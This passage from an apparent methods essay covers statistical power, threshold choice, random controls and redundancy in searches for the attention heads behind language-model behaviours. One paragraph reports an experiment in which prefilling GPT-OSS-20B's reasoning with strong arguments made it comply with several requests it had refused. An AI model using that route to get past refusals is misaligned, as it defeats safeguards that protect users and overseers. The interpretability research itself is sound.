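| Prompts | Standard error (nats) | Minimum detectable effect (nats) | Chance of finding a given case B head | Expected number found, of 40 |
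|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.49 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.7 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 46% | 19 |
| 900 | 0.017 | 0.08 | 97% | 39 |

With 100 prompts, if the tests are independent, the chance that the search misses all forty heads is 0.982^40, or about 48%. In practice, a researcher ablates every head on the same prompts, so the errors may be correlated. Correlation could raise or lower this probability, but it wouldn't change the expected number of heads found. To find each head 80% of the time, the search would need about 610 prompts.

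In Case A, by contrast, an effect of 4 nats is 80 standard errors from zero with 100 prompts. If the standard deviation were known in advance, even one prompt would nearly always be enough to detect it. Small samples mostly hide small effects, so when a search misses a head that dominates on every prompt, the cause is usually something other than sample size, such as a faulty ablation, a saturated measure, a gap in coverage or compensation by other heads.

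The heads that pass in a small search look more important than they are. With 100 prompts, a case B head passes only if its measured effect is above 0.2 nats, twice its true effect. A researcher could easily report one such head as a weak but special contributor and never suspect that the other thirty-nine contribute too.

With 400 prompts, about nineteen of the forty heads pass and twenty-one fail, although all forty are identical. Concluding that the heads that pass matter and the others do not would be an example of what Reblitz-Richardson (2026) calls the overlap fallacy. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* describes how Reblitz-Richardson made this mistake in research on refusal. With 11 pairs of prompts, one intervention cleared its minimum detectable effect and another did not, and the first write-up described them as different in kind. A direct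 comparison of the two effects, with 23 pairs, showed that they differed in degree.

Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect from existing data before collecting more prompts. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, this calculation showed that no practical number of prompts would help. The model already refused between 83% and 100% of the relevant prompts, so the measure was nearly saturated, and more data would reduce only random error.

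### Effects that vary between prompts

The example assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the number of prompts needed grows with the square of that figure. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the variation in GPT-2 Small for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They calculated each edge's exact effect for each input, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean.

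Méloux and colleagues describe this noise as a fundamental instability, but it is fairly low for the purpose of estimating an average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, a few dozen prompts are enough to detect the effect with Bonferroni correction, whatever the effect's size. Case B is pessimistic by comparison, because it assumes a standard deviation five times the mean. The noise was worse when Méloux and colleagues used a gradient-based estimate instead of exact effects, and the standard deviation then often exceeded the mean. A researcher should therefore calculate the standard deviation from their own ablations before deciding how many prompts to use.

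The lists of selected edges varied far more. Méloux and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B for circuits, which are sets of edges that together carry out a task. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and choosing a later year. For each model and task, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, ran the whole search on each, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index (the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either).

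The mean Jaccard index was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. The mean was higher for circuits from newly generated datasets (0.790) and from paraphrased prompts (0.799, excluding subject-verb agreement). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Some of the instability may come from poor circuits. Across the search settings tried in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits for indirect object identification contained only 3 to 12 edges, so one borderline edge could change the index a lot. Run in isolation, these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

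Repeated searches can also return different lists of heads when the model hasn't changed. In case B with 400 prompts, each search finds a different subset of about 46% of the same forty heads, and two independent searches would have a Jaccard index of about 0.30. With 900 prompts on the same model, the index would be about 0.95. The lists differ because the true effects lie close to the cutoff, where noise determines which heads pass. If two runs disagree, it is better to check how close the effects are to the cutoff than to conclude that the computation moves between heads.

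In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) followed up this work by separating two causes of disagreement between circuits. The first is a noisy scoring method. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with their own edge-scoring method agreed with each other at least as well as those found with the standard method, and often better.

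The second cause is a real difference between prompts. Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. This evidence is less direct than an ablation because the edge scores are estimates, but the pattern appeared in both models and all three tasks they examined this way.

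This is one way a search with a small sample can still miss a large effect. Suppose a search uses 100 prompts, five from each of 20 templates, and one head contributes 4 nats on a single template and nothing on the others. Its average effect is 0.2 nats. The few large values also raise the standard deviation to about 1 nat, so the average is only two standard errors from zero and fails the corrected test. On the five prompts where the head matters, its effect is about 18 standard errors from zero, so it would pass easily even if the correction covered all 23,040 combinations of head and template. Calculating effects separately for each template requires no extra runs of the model.

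### When the measure is a yes or a no

Some searches record only whether the model did something, for instance whether it refused. Suppose a model refuses all 30 test prompts, and it still refuses all 30 after an ablation. It is tempting to write that the ablation had no effect. But if the ablation made the model comply with a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no compliance in 30 would be:

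(1 − p)³⁰

This probability stays above 5% until p reaches 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the observation is compatible with an ablation that breaks almost one refusal in ten. Lowering this upper limit to 1% would take 299 prompts with no changes. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of prompts, which gives 10% for 30 prompts.

Reblitz-Richardson reports an experiment in which a result of zero was badly misleading. It tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, would drop a refusal if its reasoning began with an argument in favour of the request. None of the seven refusals changed, so the model appeared firmly committed to refusing. But with zero changes in seven trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change is 43% by the rule of three and 35% by the exact formula. A later experiment used increasingly strong arguments, and the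 strongest made the model comply with six of ten requests it had refused, and five of ten when repeated. The first experiment had too few items and used an argument too weak to move a model that was already certain to refuse.

A continuous measure taken from the same 30 runs would usually reveal more, as the logit difference did in OLMoE.

### Setting an upper limit on the effect

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with an effect of zero, and they may also be compatible with quite large effects. An equivalence test can show that an effect is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and counts the effect as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. A small or noisy experiment has a wide interval and fails this test, so collecting too little data can't produce evidence of absence.

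A head with a measured effect of 0.02 nats and a standard error of 0.05 has an upper limit at 95% confidence of 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.10 nats. If the behaviour is worth 4 nats and the margin is a tenth of that, the head passes because its upper limit is well below 0.4 nats.

The same method can be applied to a whole search. In case C, where every single-head effect is zero, the largest of 1,152 measured effects would typically be about 0.16 nats from noise alone, with 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its upper limit would be about 0.25. The researcher could report that ablating any single head reduces the behaviour on these prompts by no more than a tenth. This claim needs no Bonferroni correction because it requires every head to pass the test.

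A statement like this is much more useful than "no head was significant". It rules out a head like the one in case A but leaves open cases B and C, which a search of single heads cannot settle. But it bounds only the effect of removing a head, which may be far smaller than the head's normal contribution if other components compensate for the loss.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applied an equivalence test to a different null result. The experiment altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked each whether its computation had changed. Ferrara scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Over 11,216 paired trials the AUROC was 0.5007, and the test limited any advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 percentage points.

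Even a limit this tight applies only to the measure that produced it. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, so its answers alone could not distinguish altered from unaltered runs, and their AUROC was exactly 0.5. Its confidence in that answer did distinguish them, with an AUROC of 0.647.

### Checking that the search can find a known answer

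All these calculations assume that the search works as designed. A positive control tests this by running the same search on a case where the responsible components are known. If the search misses them, its failure to find components elsewhere is little evidence that none exist.

For attention heads, the usual control is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, because earlier research mapped the circuit for this task in detail. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran six search methods from their software library, CircuitKIT, on the task. They counted how many of 15 heads from the known circuit appeared among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

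| Method | How it chooses components | Reference heads found, of 15 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient at one point | 9 | 0.600 |
| EAP-IG | Gradient averaged along a straight path between two inputs | 9 | 0.600 |
| EAP-GP | Gradient averaged along a path fitted to the model | 10 | 0.667 |
| ACDC | Removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter | 2 | 0.133 |
| IBCircuit | Learns which components it can mask | 5 | 0.333 |
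| CD-T | Splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0 | 0 |

GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so 15 chosen at random would include 1.4 of the reference heads on average. ACDC found two, which is hardly better than chance. Seth and colleagues attribute this to forcing ACDC's output, which naturally varies in size, into a fixed number of components, so the figure may understate how well the method works. Even so, a search that uses ACDC this way and finds nothing may have missed the responsible components.

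CD-T is harder to judge because it found none of the reference heads, yet keeping only the components it selected preserved the behaviour well, with scores of 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests where 1 means full recovery. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLP blocks, which a list of heads cannot include. Low recall can therefore mean either that the search is weak or that the reference list is incomplete, and only a further test of the selected components can show which.

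Even the best method missed a third of the reference heads in what is probably the field's most studied circuit. Suppose someone uses a method with 60% recall to choose which heads to ablate, and the ablation test then has an 80% chance of flagging a responsible head. If that recall carries over to the new task, the audit power for any one head is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. A paper that reported only the 80% would greatly overstate the search's power.

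Where no known circuit exists, researchers can test a search on an effect they created themselves. Ferrara ran the same tests on a model trained specifically to report such changes, and it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for directions along which a model's loss is unusually flat and found none. The fitted exponent was close to 2, the ordinary value, in every direction measured. The same procedure gave an exponent of 4.00 on a planted flat case, so it would probably have detected a real one.

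Sometimes the control shows that the test cannot work. Reblitz-Richardson measured how strongly certain directions in OLMo 3 7B overlapped with a set of directions associated with moral content. Other moral directions, which should have overlapped strongly, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the benchmark of 0.557 for random directions. A low score at that position in the prompt therefore could not show that moral content was absent.

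A positive control should be about as hard to find as whatever the search is meant to rule out. Finding a head that contributes 4 nats is little evidence that the search could find heads that contribute 0.1. Researchers can make a harder control by weakening a known head instead of removing it. If a head contributes 4 nats and the measure falls in proportion, reducing the head's output by 2.5% should lower the measure by 0.1 nats, and researchers can check whether the search detects the change. This control is still somewhat too easy, because weakening the head also shrinks the variation between prompts. A search that fails it therefore has little chance of finding the heads in case B.

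## Setting the threshold that decides which heads count

Even when a search covers every head and measures each effect accurately, it ends in a null result if the threshold is too high.

### Kinds of threshold

Researchers use five main kinds of threshold. The table applies examples of each to case B, in which forty of 1,152 heads each contribute 0.1 nats to a behaviour worth 4 nats. Every row except the last assumes the researcher knows the effects exactly.

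| Kind of threshold | Example | Heads counted in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect size | Effect above 0.5 nats | 0 |
| Share of the total effect | Effect above 5% of the behaviour (0.2 nats) | 0 |
| Share of the total effect | Effect above 2% of the behaviour (0.08 nats) | 40 |
| Top K | The eight largest effects | 8 |
| Ratio to a baseline | Effect above 1.5 times the average head's | 40 |
| Statistical significance | Passes a Bonferroni-corrected test on 400 prompts | about 19 |

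A fixed effect size is easy to state, but it applies only to the measure it was set for. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) trained a thin interface around part of Gemma 4 31B so that it could copy bit strings and do other non-language tasks. A head counted as critical if zeroing it raised the per-bit error rate by more than 0.03. A search that measures effects in nats can't use that threshold.

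A top-K rule always returns K heads, so it can never produce a null result. It would return eight heads from a model in which no head mattered, and in case B it returns eight of forty identical heads.

A threshold set as a share of the total effect is easier to interpret, but the total should be the drop in performance when the whole behaviour disappears. The sum of the single-head effects is a poor substitute because it is zero in case C, where either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour.

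Each head in case B carries 2.5% of the behaviour, so a 5% cutoff excludes them all and a 2% cutoff includes them all. Collecting more prompts doesn't resolve this difference. The next table assumes, as before, that every head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

| Prompts | Carriers above 5% | Other heads above 5% | Carriers above 2% | Other heads above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
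| 100 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 26 | 61 |
| 400 | 0.001 | 0 | 32 | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 0 |

With the 5% cutoff, more prompts only make the null result more certain. The 2% cutoff gives the right answer with enough prompts, but with 100 prompts most of the heads it counts do nothing. A cutoff can be too high to detect the effects of heads in a given model, or low enough that noise exceeds it, and the researcher has to check for both problems.

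### Thresholds in automated searches

ACDC, the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, applies a fixed cutoff over and over. It works on edges between components and goes backwards from the model's output. At each edge it substitutes the signal from a prompt that lacks the behaviour. It then computes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm deletes the edge permanently and moves on:

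delete the edge if (divergence without it − divergence with it) < τ

Because the deletions accumulate, many small losses can add up to a large one without any step reaching τ. Suppose each of the forty heads in case B has one edge to the output, and the model has only two possible answers. Deleting the first edge raises the divergence by less than 0.0001, since the model still assigns the right answer a probability close to 1. Deleting the fortieth raises the divergence by 0.047. Conmy and colleagues used τ = 0.0575 for one search of GPT-2 Small. At that value, the algorithm would delete all forty edges and eliminate the behaviour.

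Conmy and colleagues also ran a search with τ = 0.00398. In case B, that threshold would delete twelve edges and keep twenty-eight, although all forty are identical. The order in which the algorithm visited the edges would determine which twelve it deleted. On one task, they found that the order affected their results.

The two thresholds gave very different circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The search with the higher threshold selected nine heads, all among the 26 in a circuit that researchers had mapped by hand. It left out the negative heads, which lower the score of the right answer. The search with the lower threshold kept 443 of 32,923 edges and found negative heads, but also several heads that the manual study had not listed. These may be false positives, or the manual study may have missed them.

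On another task, completing Python documentation in a small model, the circuit had 34 edges at τ = 0.095 and 258 at τ = 0.005. The larger circuit matched the full model's predictions better, with a divergence of 0.33 instead of 1.2. The size of the circuit therefore depends on how closely it is required to match the full model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues wanted to know whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. So that their choice of threshold could not favour their hypothesis, they tested eleven thresholds on a control set that mixed words in proportion to their frequency in the training data. For each model, they picked a threshold that no other beat on both circuit size and accuracy, and applied it unchanged to every frequency band.

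Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuits two- to threefold, but changed how well a circuit found on one frequency band worked on another by at most 5.5 percentage points. For Pythia 410M, whose selected circuit kept about 3,500 of 80,581 edges, a threefold change could give as few as about 1,200 edges or as many as about 10,000. A claim about how many edges take part would therefore depend heavily on the threshold, whereas the paper's claim that circuits from different bands are largely interchangeable does not.

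### What a sweep of thresholds can reveal

The simplest way to see how much a cutoff matters is to try several. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* does this for induction in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Its cutoff applies to attention selectivity, which is a head's attention to the token it should copy, compared with a baseline. At each cutoff, it ablates all the heads above the cutoff together. The sweep therefore shows the effect of removing more and more heads with the right attention pattern, but not the effect of each head separately.

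The test had 2,000 sequences. In each cell below, the first number is how many heads the cutoff selected, and the second is how many answers were still correct after the ablation.

| Model | Right answers before | Cutoff of 100 | Cutoff of 50 | Cutoff of 30 | Cutoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 2 heads, 1 left | 3 heads, 1 left | more heads, no further fall | more heads, no further fall |
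| OLMoE | 96 | 3 heads, about 1 left | 4 heads, 0 left | 4 heads, 0 left | 0 left |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | not given | 3 heads, 5 left | 6 heads, 1 left | 11 heads, 0 left |

In OLMo 1B, two heads account for nearly the whole effect, and lowering the cutoff adds heads that make no visible difference. In OLMoE, cutoffs of 30 and 50 select the same four heads. In Pythia 1B, the list keeps growing, from three heads to six to eleven.

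A plateau, where the list stays the same over a range of cutoffs, suggests a gap between the scores of the heads that pass and those of the rest. Within that range, the exact cutoff doesn't matter. A steady slope suggests that the scores are spread continuously, so the list depends largely on the cutoff. This can happen because many heads contribute by different amounts, or because noise has blurred a real gap.

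A plateau isn't evidence that only a few heads matter, though. In case B with 2,500 prompts, any cutoff between about 0.04 and 0.07 nats gives a list of almost exactly forty heads. The number of heads on the plateau distinguishes case B from case A, where one head does everything. Case B also has a second plateau, at zero heads, for every cutoff above about 0.14 nats. A researcher who tried only those cutoffs would conclude that the null result was robust.

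The slope in Pythia 1B is also weaker evidence than it looks for the claim in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that the circuit is distributed, with a substantial contribution from heads with selectivity between 10 and 50. Ablating the first three heads already removed 76 of the 81 right answers, so the other eight could affect only the last five. The measured damage therefore barely changes after the first cutoff, even as more heads are added. A continuous measure such as the logit difference might still show that the eight heads matter.

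The selectivity ratio also has a problem. The paper defines the baseline as attention spread evenly over the other tokens. In a sequence of 256 tokens, that would be about 0.4% per token, so no ratio could exceed 255, yet the paper reports one of 98 million for a head that attends to the previous token. The reported ratio presumably uses the head's measured attention to other tokens as its baseline. If so, a head that spends almost all its attention on the first token could pass with only a little attention on the token to be copied.

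### Calibrating the cutoff

A threshold is calibrated if the researcher sets it from the effects measured in a control where the components have no special role in the behaviour. The right control depends on which kind of false positive the researcher wants to rule out.

**Matched random controls** help to rule out the possibility that removing any heads of this number, from these layers, would have done the same damage. The researcher repeatedly draws random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, leaving out the selected heads, and ablates each one. If b of R random sets have an effect at least as large as the selected set's, then:

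p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The number of draws limits how small p can be. With 20 draws, p can't fall below 1/21 (about 0.048), even if the selected set beats all of them.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used this test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They ranked its heads in twelve ways, each based on attention to the relevant part of an image, and took the top 100 from each ranking. In one experiment, they blocked the selected heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In another, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen region and measured how far the answer followed that region.

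For blocking, the random sets had almost no effect on average, while two of the selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than all 250 of their random controls. Sets designed to cause general damage, including whole layers, scored at most 0.025. For steering, single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and no selected set did significantly better than its controls. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier papers on such heads had each compared them with a single random draw. With a spread this wide, a single draw could have made the same heads look excellent or useless.

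They report that only those two sets passed the blocking test after correction for testing twelve, but the other ten had only 20 controls each. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of the twelve p-values by twelve, the next by eleven, and so on. The best of these ten came third, so its p-value rose from 0.048 to about 0.48. Several of the ten beat all 20 of their controls and still had no chance of passing on their own. Their null results came from having too few control draws.

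A permutation test can account for choices the researcher made during the analysis. Bektursun scored 192 heads in Gemma on how strongly they copied words in English text, and 38 scored more than 1.5 times the average. Four heads that were among the most important for the tasks without language were all in this group. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of all four being in it would be 0.0013. But Bektursun could have used a different text score or cutoff. A further test therefore shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times, each time picking the best of three scores and three cutoffs. The probability rose to 0.013.

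Even this is probably too favourable. Five heads, not four, ranked first or second on at least one task, and the fifth ranked only 114th on the text score. Counting it raises the simple probability from 0.0013 to 0.006. If allowing for the choice of score and cutoff raised that by the same factor of ten, the result would be about 0.06, although the two adjustments may not simply multiply.

For a search that ablates heads one at a time, a permutation test can set the threshold. If removing a head has no systematic effect, its fall on a given prompt is about as likely to be negative as positive. The researcher flips the signs of a random half of the prompts, using the same flips for every head, and records the largest average fall among all 1,152 heads. The threshold is the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of several thousand repetitions. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation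 of 0.5 nats, it would be about 0.2 nats if the heads' errors are independent. Correlated errors usually lower the threshold, an effect that the Bonferroni correction does not account for.

**False discovery rate** control limits the proportion of false positives among the heads that pass. Researchers usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one below 5% × its rank / the number of heads. Every head up to that point passes, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be false positives. In case B with 400 prompts, the procedure would find about 32 of the forty heads, along with one or two that do nothing. The Bonferroni correction would find about 19 and almost never include a false one. When the aim is to show whether a behaviour is distributed, an occasional false positive is usually worth accepting to find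 the extra heads.

**Control events** can reveal effects that are real but unrelated to the behaviour. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. A code such as N18.9 begins with a letter for a broad clinical area, and the model writes that letter as a separate token. Saha Roy measured how much each of the model's 1,600 heads supported the chosen letter over the others.

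The control events were positions in ordinary prose, away from any code, where the model was not choosing a letter. Saha Roy assigned a random letter as the "answer" at each position and ran the same analysis. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set to 5%, flagged 309 heads as positive and 282 as negative.

The correction worked as intended. It guards against effects that are really zero, and these effects were real. Some heads make the model's preferences among letters generally sharper or flatter, which shifts the score of any letter at any position. The sixteen largest effects averaged 0.16 nats at control events, compared with 0.26 where the model chose a letter, so a fixed cutoff of 0.1 nats would not have separated the two.

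Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's average effect at control events from its average effect at real decisions. As a check, Saha Roy tested one half of the control events against the other, which gave no discoveries. A researcher studying refusal could do something similar by measuring each head's effect on refusal words at points where the model has no request to refuse.

The last step is **held-out confirmation**. The researcher fixes the cutoff and the list of heads on one set of prompts, then measures the heads' effects on another, as Huang did for copying in GPT-2 Small. This also corrects the exaggerated effects that small samples produce. If a case B head passes the cutoff on 100 prompts, its measured effect should fall back to about 0.1 nats on new ones. If the researcher adjusts the cutoff after seeing the second set, that set no longer counts as held out.

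### How controls can mislead

A single random control set may be very unusual. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing the eleven selected heads reduced Pythia 1B's accuracy from about 4% to zero, while removing the original random control set raised it to 36%. Accuracy averaged 8.02% across the eight other random sets, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points.

Compared with the first draw, the selected heads appear to account for 36 points, about nine times the model's original accuracy. They account for 8 points compared with the average of the other eight draws, and almost nothing compared with the lowest, 0.65%. The paper tested several explanations for the jump to 36% but could not reproduce it by removing the suspected heads alone. It recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect. That seems too few for a spread this wide, and a researcher can't tell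 from a single draw that the spread is narrow.

Random heads from the same layers may also take part in the behaviour. In OLMoE, ablating the four selected heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but ablating four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.30%. The paper suggests that these layers contain many other heads related to induction. If so, the control understates how much the selected heads matter, and the plateau at four heads understates how many heads are involved. The 1.30% also comes from a single random draw. For a larger set of heads in the same model, nine random draws gave accuracies from 3.85% to 15.60%, most of them above the baseline.

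Too few draws can also distort significance tests. In an earlier version of the diagnosis study, Saha Roy used a different head score and tested it on a case where it should have worked. The score passed on 73 of 100 summaries when compared with 20 random draws, but on only 44 when compared with 200. Saha Roy later abandoned it because its test flagged heads in all 800 simulated trials where there was nothing to find.

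### Combining several thresholds

A researcher can keep only what survives many threshold settings rather than rely on one cutoff. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) did this with graphs of connections between learned features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each setting had one threshold for features and another for edges, both based on cumulative shares of total influence. Parekh then counted how often each edge survived. Edges that survived in every setting formed the core, those that survived in at least half but not all were "contingent", and the rest were "noise".

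This works only if the settings are not nested. If each looser setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the edges that survive all of them are just those of the strictest setting. Parekh avoided this by pairing a strict threshold for features with a loose one for edges, and the reverse. With nine such settings, the core that survived all of them matched a single setting on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma. In a causal test on 20 prompts, inserting the core features' activity from another prompt moved the answer 57% as far as inserting the activity of every feature that any setting kept. Inserting the activity of the same number of random features moved it 20% as far.

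Parekh reports that the core is about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that any setting kept. But the detailed counts that match this ratio come from three nested settings, where the factor of 40 measures only how much stricter the strictest setting was than the loosest.

When a researcher ranks heads by a single effect, every head that passes a high cutoff also passes any lower one, so the sets of selected heads are always nested. With cutoffs of 0.05, 0.08, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 nats in case B, each of the forty heads passes two of the five, so all of them count as noise. With cutoffs of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.2, each passes four of the five and counts as contingent. Survival rates therefore depend on which thresholds the researcher included, and Parekh acknowledges that they come with no guarantee about false discoveries. For single-head effects, an ensemble is more useful if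 it also varies the type of ablation or the sample of prompts.

### Significance and practical importance

A statistical significance threshold accounts for noise and doesn't require choosing a minimum effect size, but with enough data almost any effect will pass it. For example, a head that contributes 0.01 nats to a behaviour worth 4 nats would pass a Bonferroni-corrected test 80% of the time with about 61,000 prompts. Removing that head would lower the odds in favour of the right answer from about 54.6 to 1 to 54.1 to 1.

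In the diagnosis study, after subtracting the control effects, Saha Roy found that 429 heads significantly supported the model's choice of letter and 546 significantly opposed it, together 61% of the model's heads. Judged by significance alone, the behaviour is distributed over most of the network. But ablating the top eight heads together removed 62% of the model's preference for its chosen letter, while ablating eight random heads removed almost none. Saha Roy concludes that "sparsity is a question of magnitude", which seems right.

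There is therefore a good case for a fixed cutoff at the smallest effect that would matter for the purpose of the search. Someone who wants to disable a harmful behaviour may not care about a head that carries 0.25% of it. The researcher should choose the cutoff before seeing the results, and it should be larger than the effects that measurement noise alone can produce. When Saha Roy ran the same input six times, small differences in the hardware's calculations gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.046 nats. Saha Roy treated effects below 0.14 nats on a single event as indistinguishable from zero. The true limit may be nearer 0.2, since an effect is the difference between two such runs, but averaging over many events lowers the limit.

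A practical cutoff works best with a confidence interval, as in an equivalence test. A head counts as responsible if its whole interval is above the cutoff. If the whole interval is below the cutoff, the head's effect is too small to matter individually, and if the interval includes the cutoff, the head is undecided. In case B with 400 prompts, a typical head has a measured effect of 0.10 nats and an interval from 0.05 to 0.15. Its effect is too small to matter under a cutoff of 5% (0.2 nats), but the head is undecided under a cutoff of 2% (0.08 nats). An undecided result shows that more prompts are needed, which a pass-or-fail result would hide.

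### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full list of effects with their standard errors, including those of heads that missed the threshold. Other researchers can then apply their own cutoffs. A list of 1,152 effects takes up little space, and it lets readers tell forty effects of 0.1 nats from forty that are indistinguishable from zero.

The report should also give the cutoff in the units of the measure and as a share of the whole behaviour, along with when the researcher chose it and on which data. A short table or graph should show how many heads pass at lower and higher cutoffs. For random controls, the report should include the number of draws, how the researcher matched them, and the full range and average of their results. Kadir and Sonntag also recommend varying the number of selected heads and testing sets of heads whose ablation causes general damage.

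For case B with 2,500 prompts, a good report might read: "No head had an effect above 0.15 nats, or about 4% of the behaviour. Forty heads had effects between 0.07 and 0.13 nats, and no other head exceeded 0.04. The forty effects add up to about 4 nats." With a cutoff of 0.5 nats, the same search could have been published as a null result.

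## Removing components together to find redundancy

Removing one head at a time cannot reveal the pair in case C, because the remaining head still produces the whole behaviour. To find the pair, a researcher has to remove both heads in the same run, or start from a run in which neither works and restore one.

### AND, OR and additive combinations

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways components can combine and names them after logic gates. In an AND combination, a later component responds only if it receives all its inputs. In an OR combination, any one input is enough. In an additive combination, the response grows with each input.

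They built a small example of each from two attention heads and an MLP block. Each head writes the number 1, except that the second head writes 1.5 in the additive example. With x for the sum of what the heads write, and ReLU for the function that turns negative numbers into zero, the MLP block's output is:

- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- Additive: ReLU(x)

| | Output with both heads | Effect of removing head 1 | Effect of removing head 2 | Effect of removing both |
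|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The separate effects add up to more than the joint effect for AND, to less for OR, and to exactly the joint effect for the additive combination. The gap between them is the interaction:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing head 1 − effect of removing head 2

The interaction is 4 nats for the pair in case C and 0 for any two of the forty heads in case B. It is negative when the model needs both heads, either because they feed the same component or because one reads the other's output.

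This calculation works only if the measure changes in step with the heads' contributions, as the logit difference does. Accuracy in case B can stay at 100% until the last of the forty heads is removed, which looks like an OR combination even though the contributions are additive.

### The argument from the philosophy of causation

Mueller argues that ablation studies systematically miss redundant components, and draws on two situations that philosophers of causation distinguish. In overdetermination, rocks thrown by Suzy and Billy hit a bottle at the same moment. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's rock has nothing left to hit. Suzy's throw caused the break, yet the bottle would have broken without it. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, are the standard example in language models.

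Mueller expects preemption to be easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and see which others begin to matter. In overdetermination, the researcher has no first component to remove. Mueller also writes that simple ablation will find the component that normally produces the effect in a case of preemption, but this is true only if the replacement is imperfect. If Billy's rock breaks the bottle whenever Suzy's doesn't, cancelling either throw alone changes nothing, and a search that removes one component at a time finds neither.

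Mueller argues that accepting a few missed components so that a search finishes in reasonable time could bias the results, because the misses may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will consistently miss the components that store them. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the bias would be serious.

Effects in neural networks come in degrees, so a redundant component should still have a small effect, but that effect can easily fall below the search's threshold.

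Testing more varied prompts can sometimes reveal the separate roles of a redundant pair without joint ablation. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make country names more likely. On prompts that contain both kinds of term, the neurons look interchangeable. On a prompt with only geographical terms, removing the first neuron should have a clear effect.

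### A search that keeps only one of two heads

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in their own algorithm, ACDC, by running it on a one-layer transformer they built in which two heads feed an OR gate. Removing the first head's edge didn't change the output, so the algorithm deleted that edge permanently. Removing the second edge then destroyed the output, so the algorithm kept it. The resulting circuit contained only one of the two heads, and the order of testing determined which.

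On the same model, a gradient-based ranking found neither of the two heads, because the gradient is zero when both are active. A method that learns which parts to keep found one of them, along with several parts that the model did not need.

In case C, ACDC would therefore report that a single head carries the behaviour, which looks like case A. The usual check would wrongly confirm this result, since a model reduced to that head still shows the full behaviour. The mistake becomes visible only when someone removes the head from the complete model and the behaviour doesn't change.

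### Searching in both directions

Ablation removes components from a run in which the behaviour appears. In restoration, the researcher starts from a corrupted run, which uses a closely matched prompt that does not produce the behaviour. The researcher then inserts one head's output from the working run and measures how much of the behaviour comes back. The table compares the two methods for the three invented models and two other arrangements, assuming that the behaviour is worth 4 nats in each.

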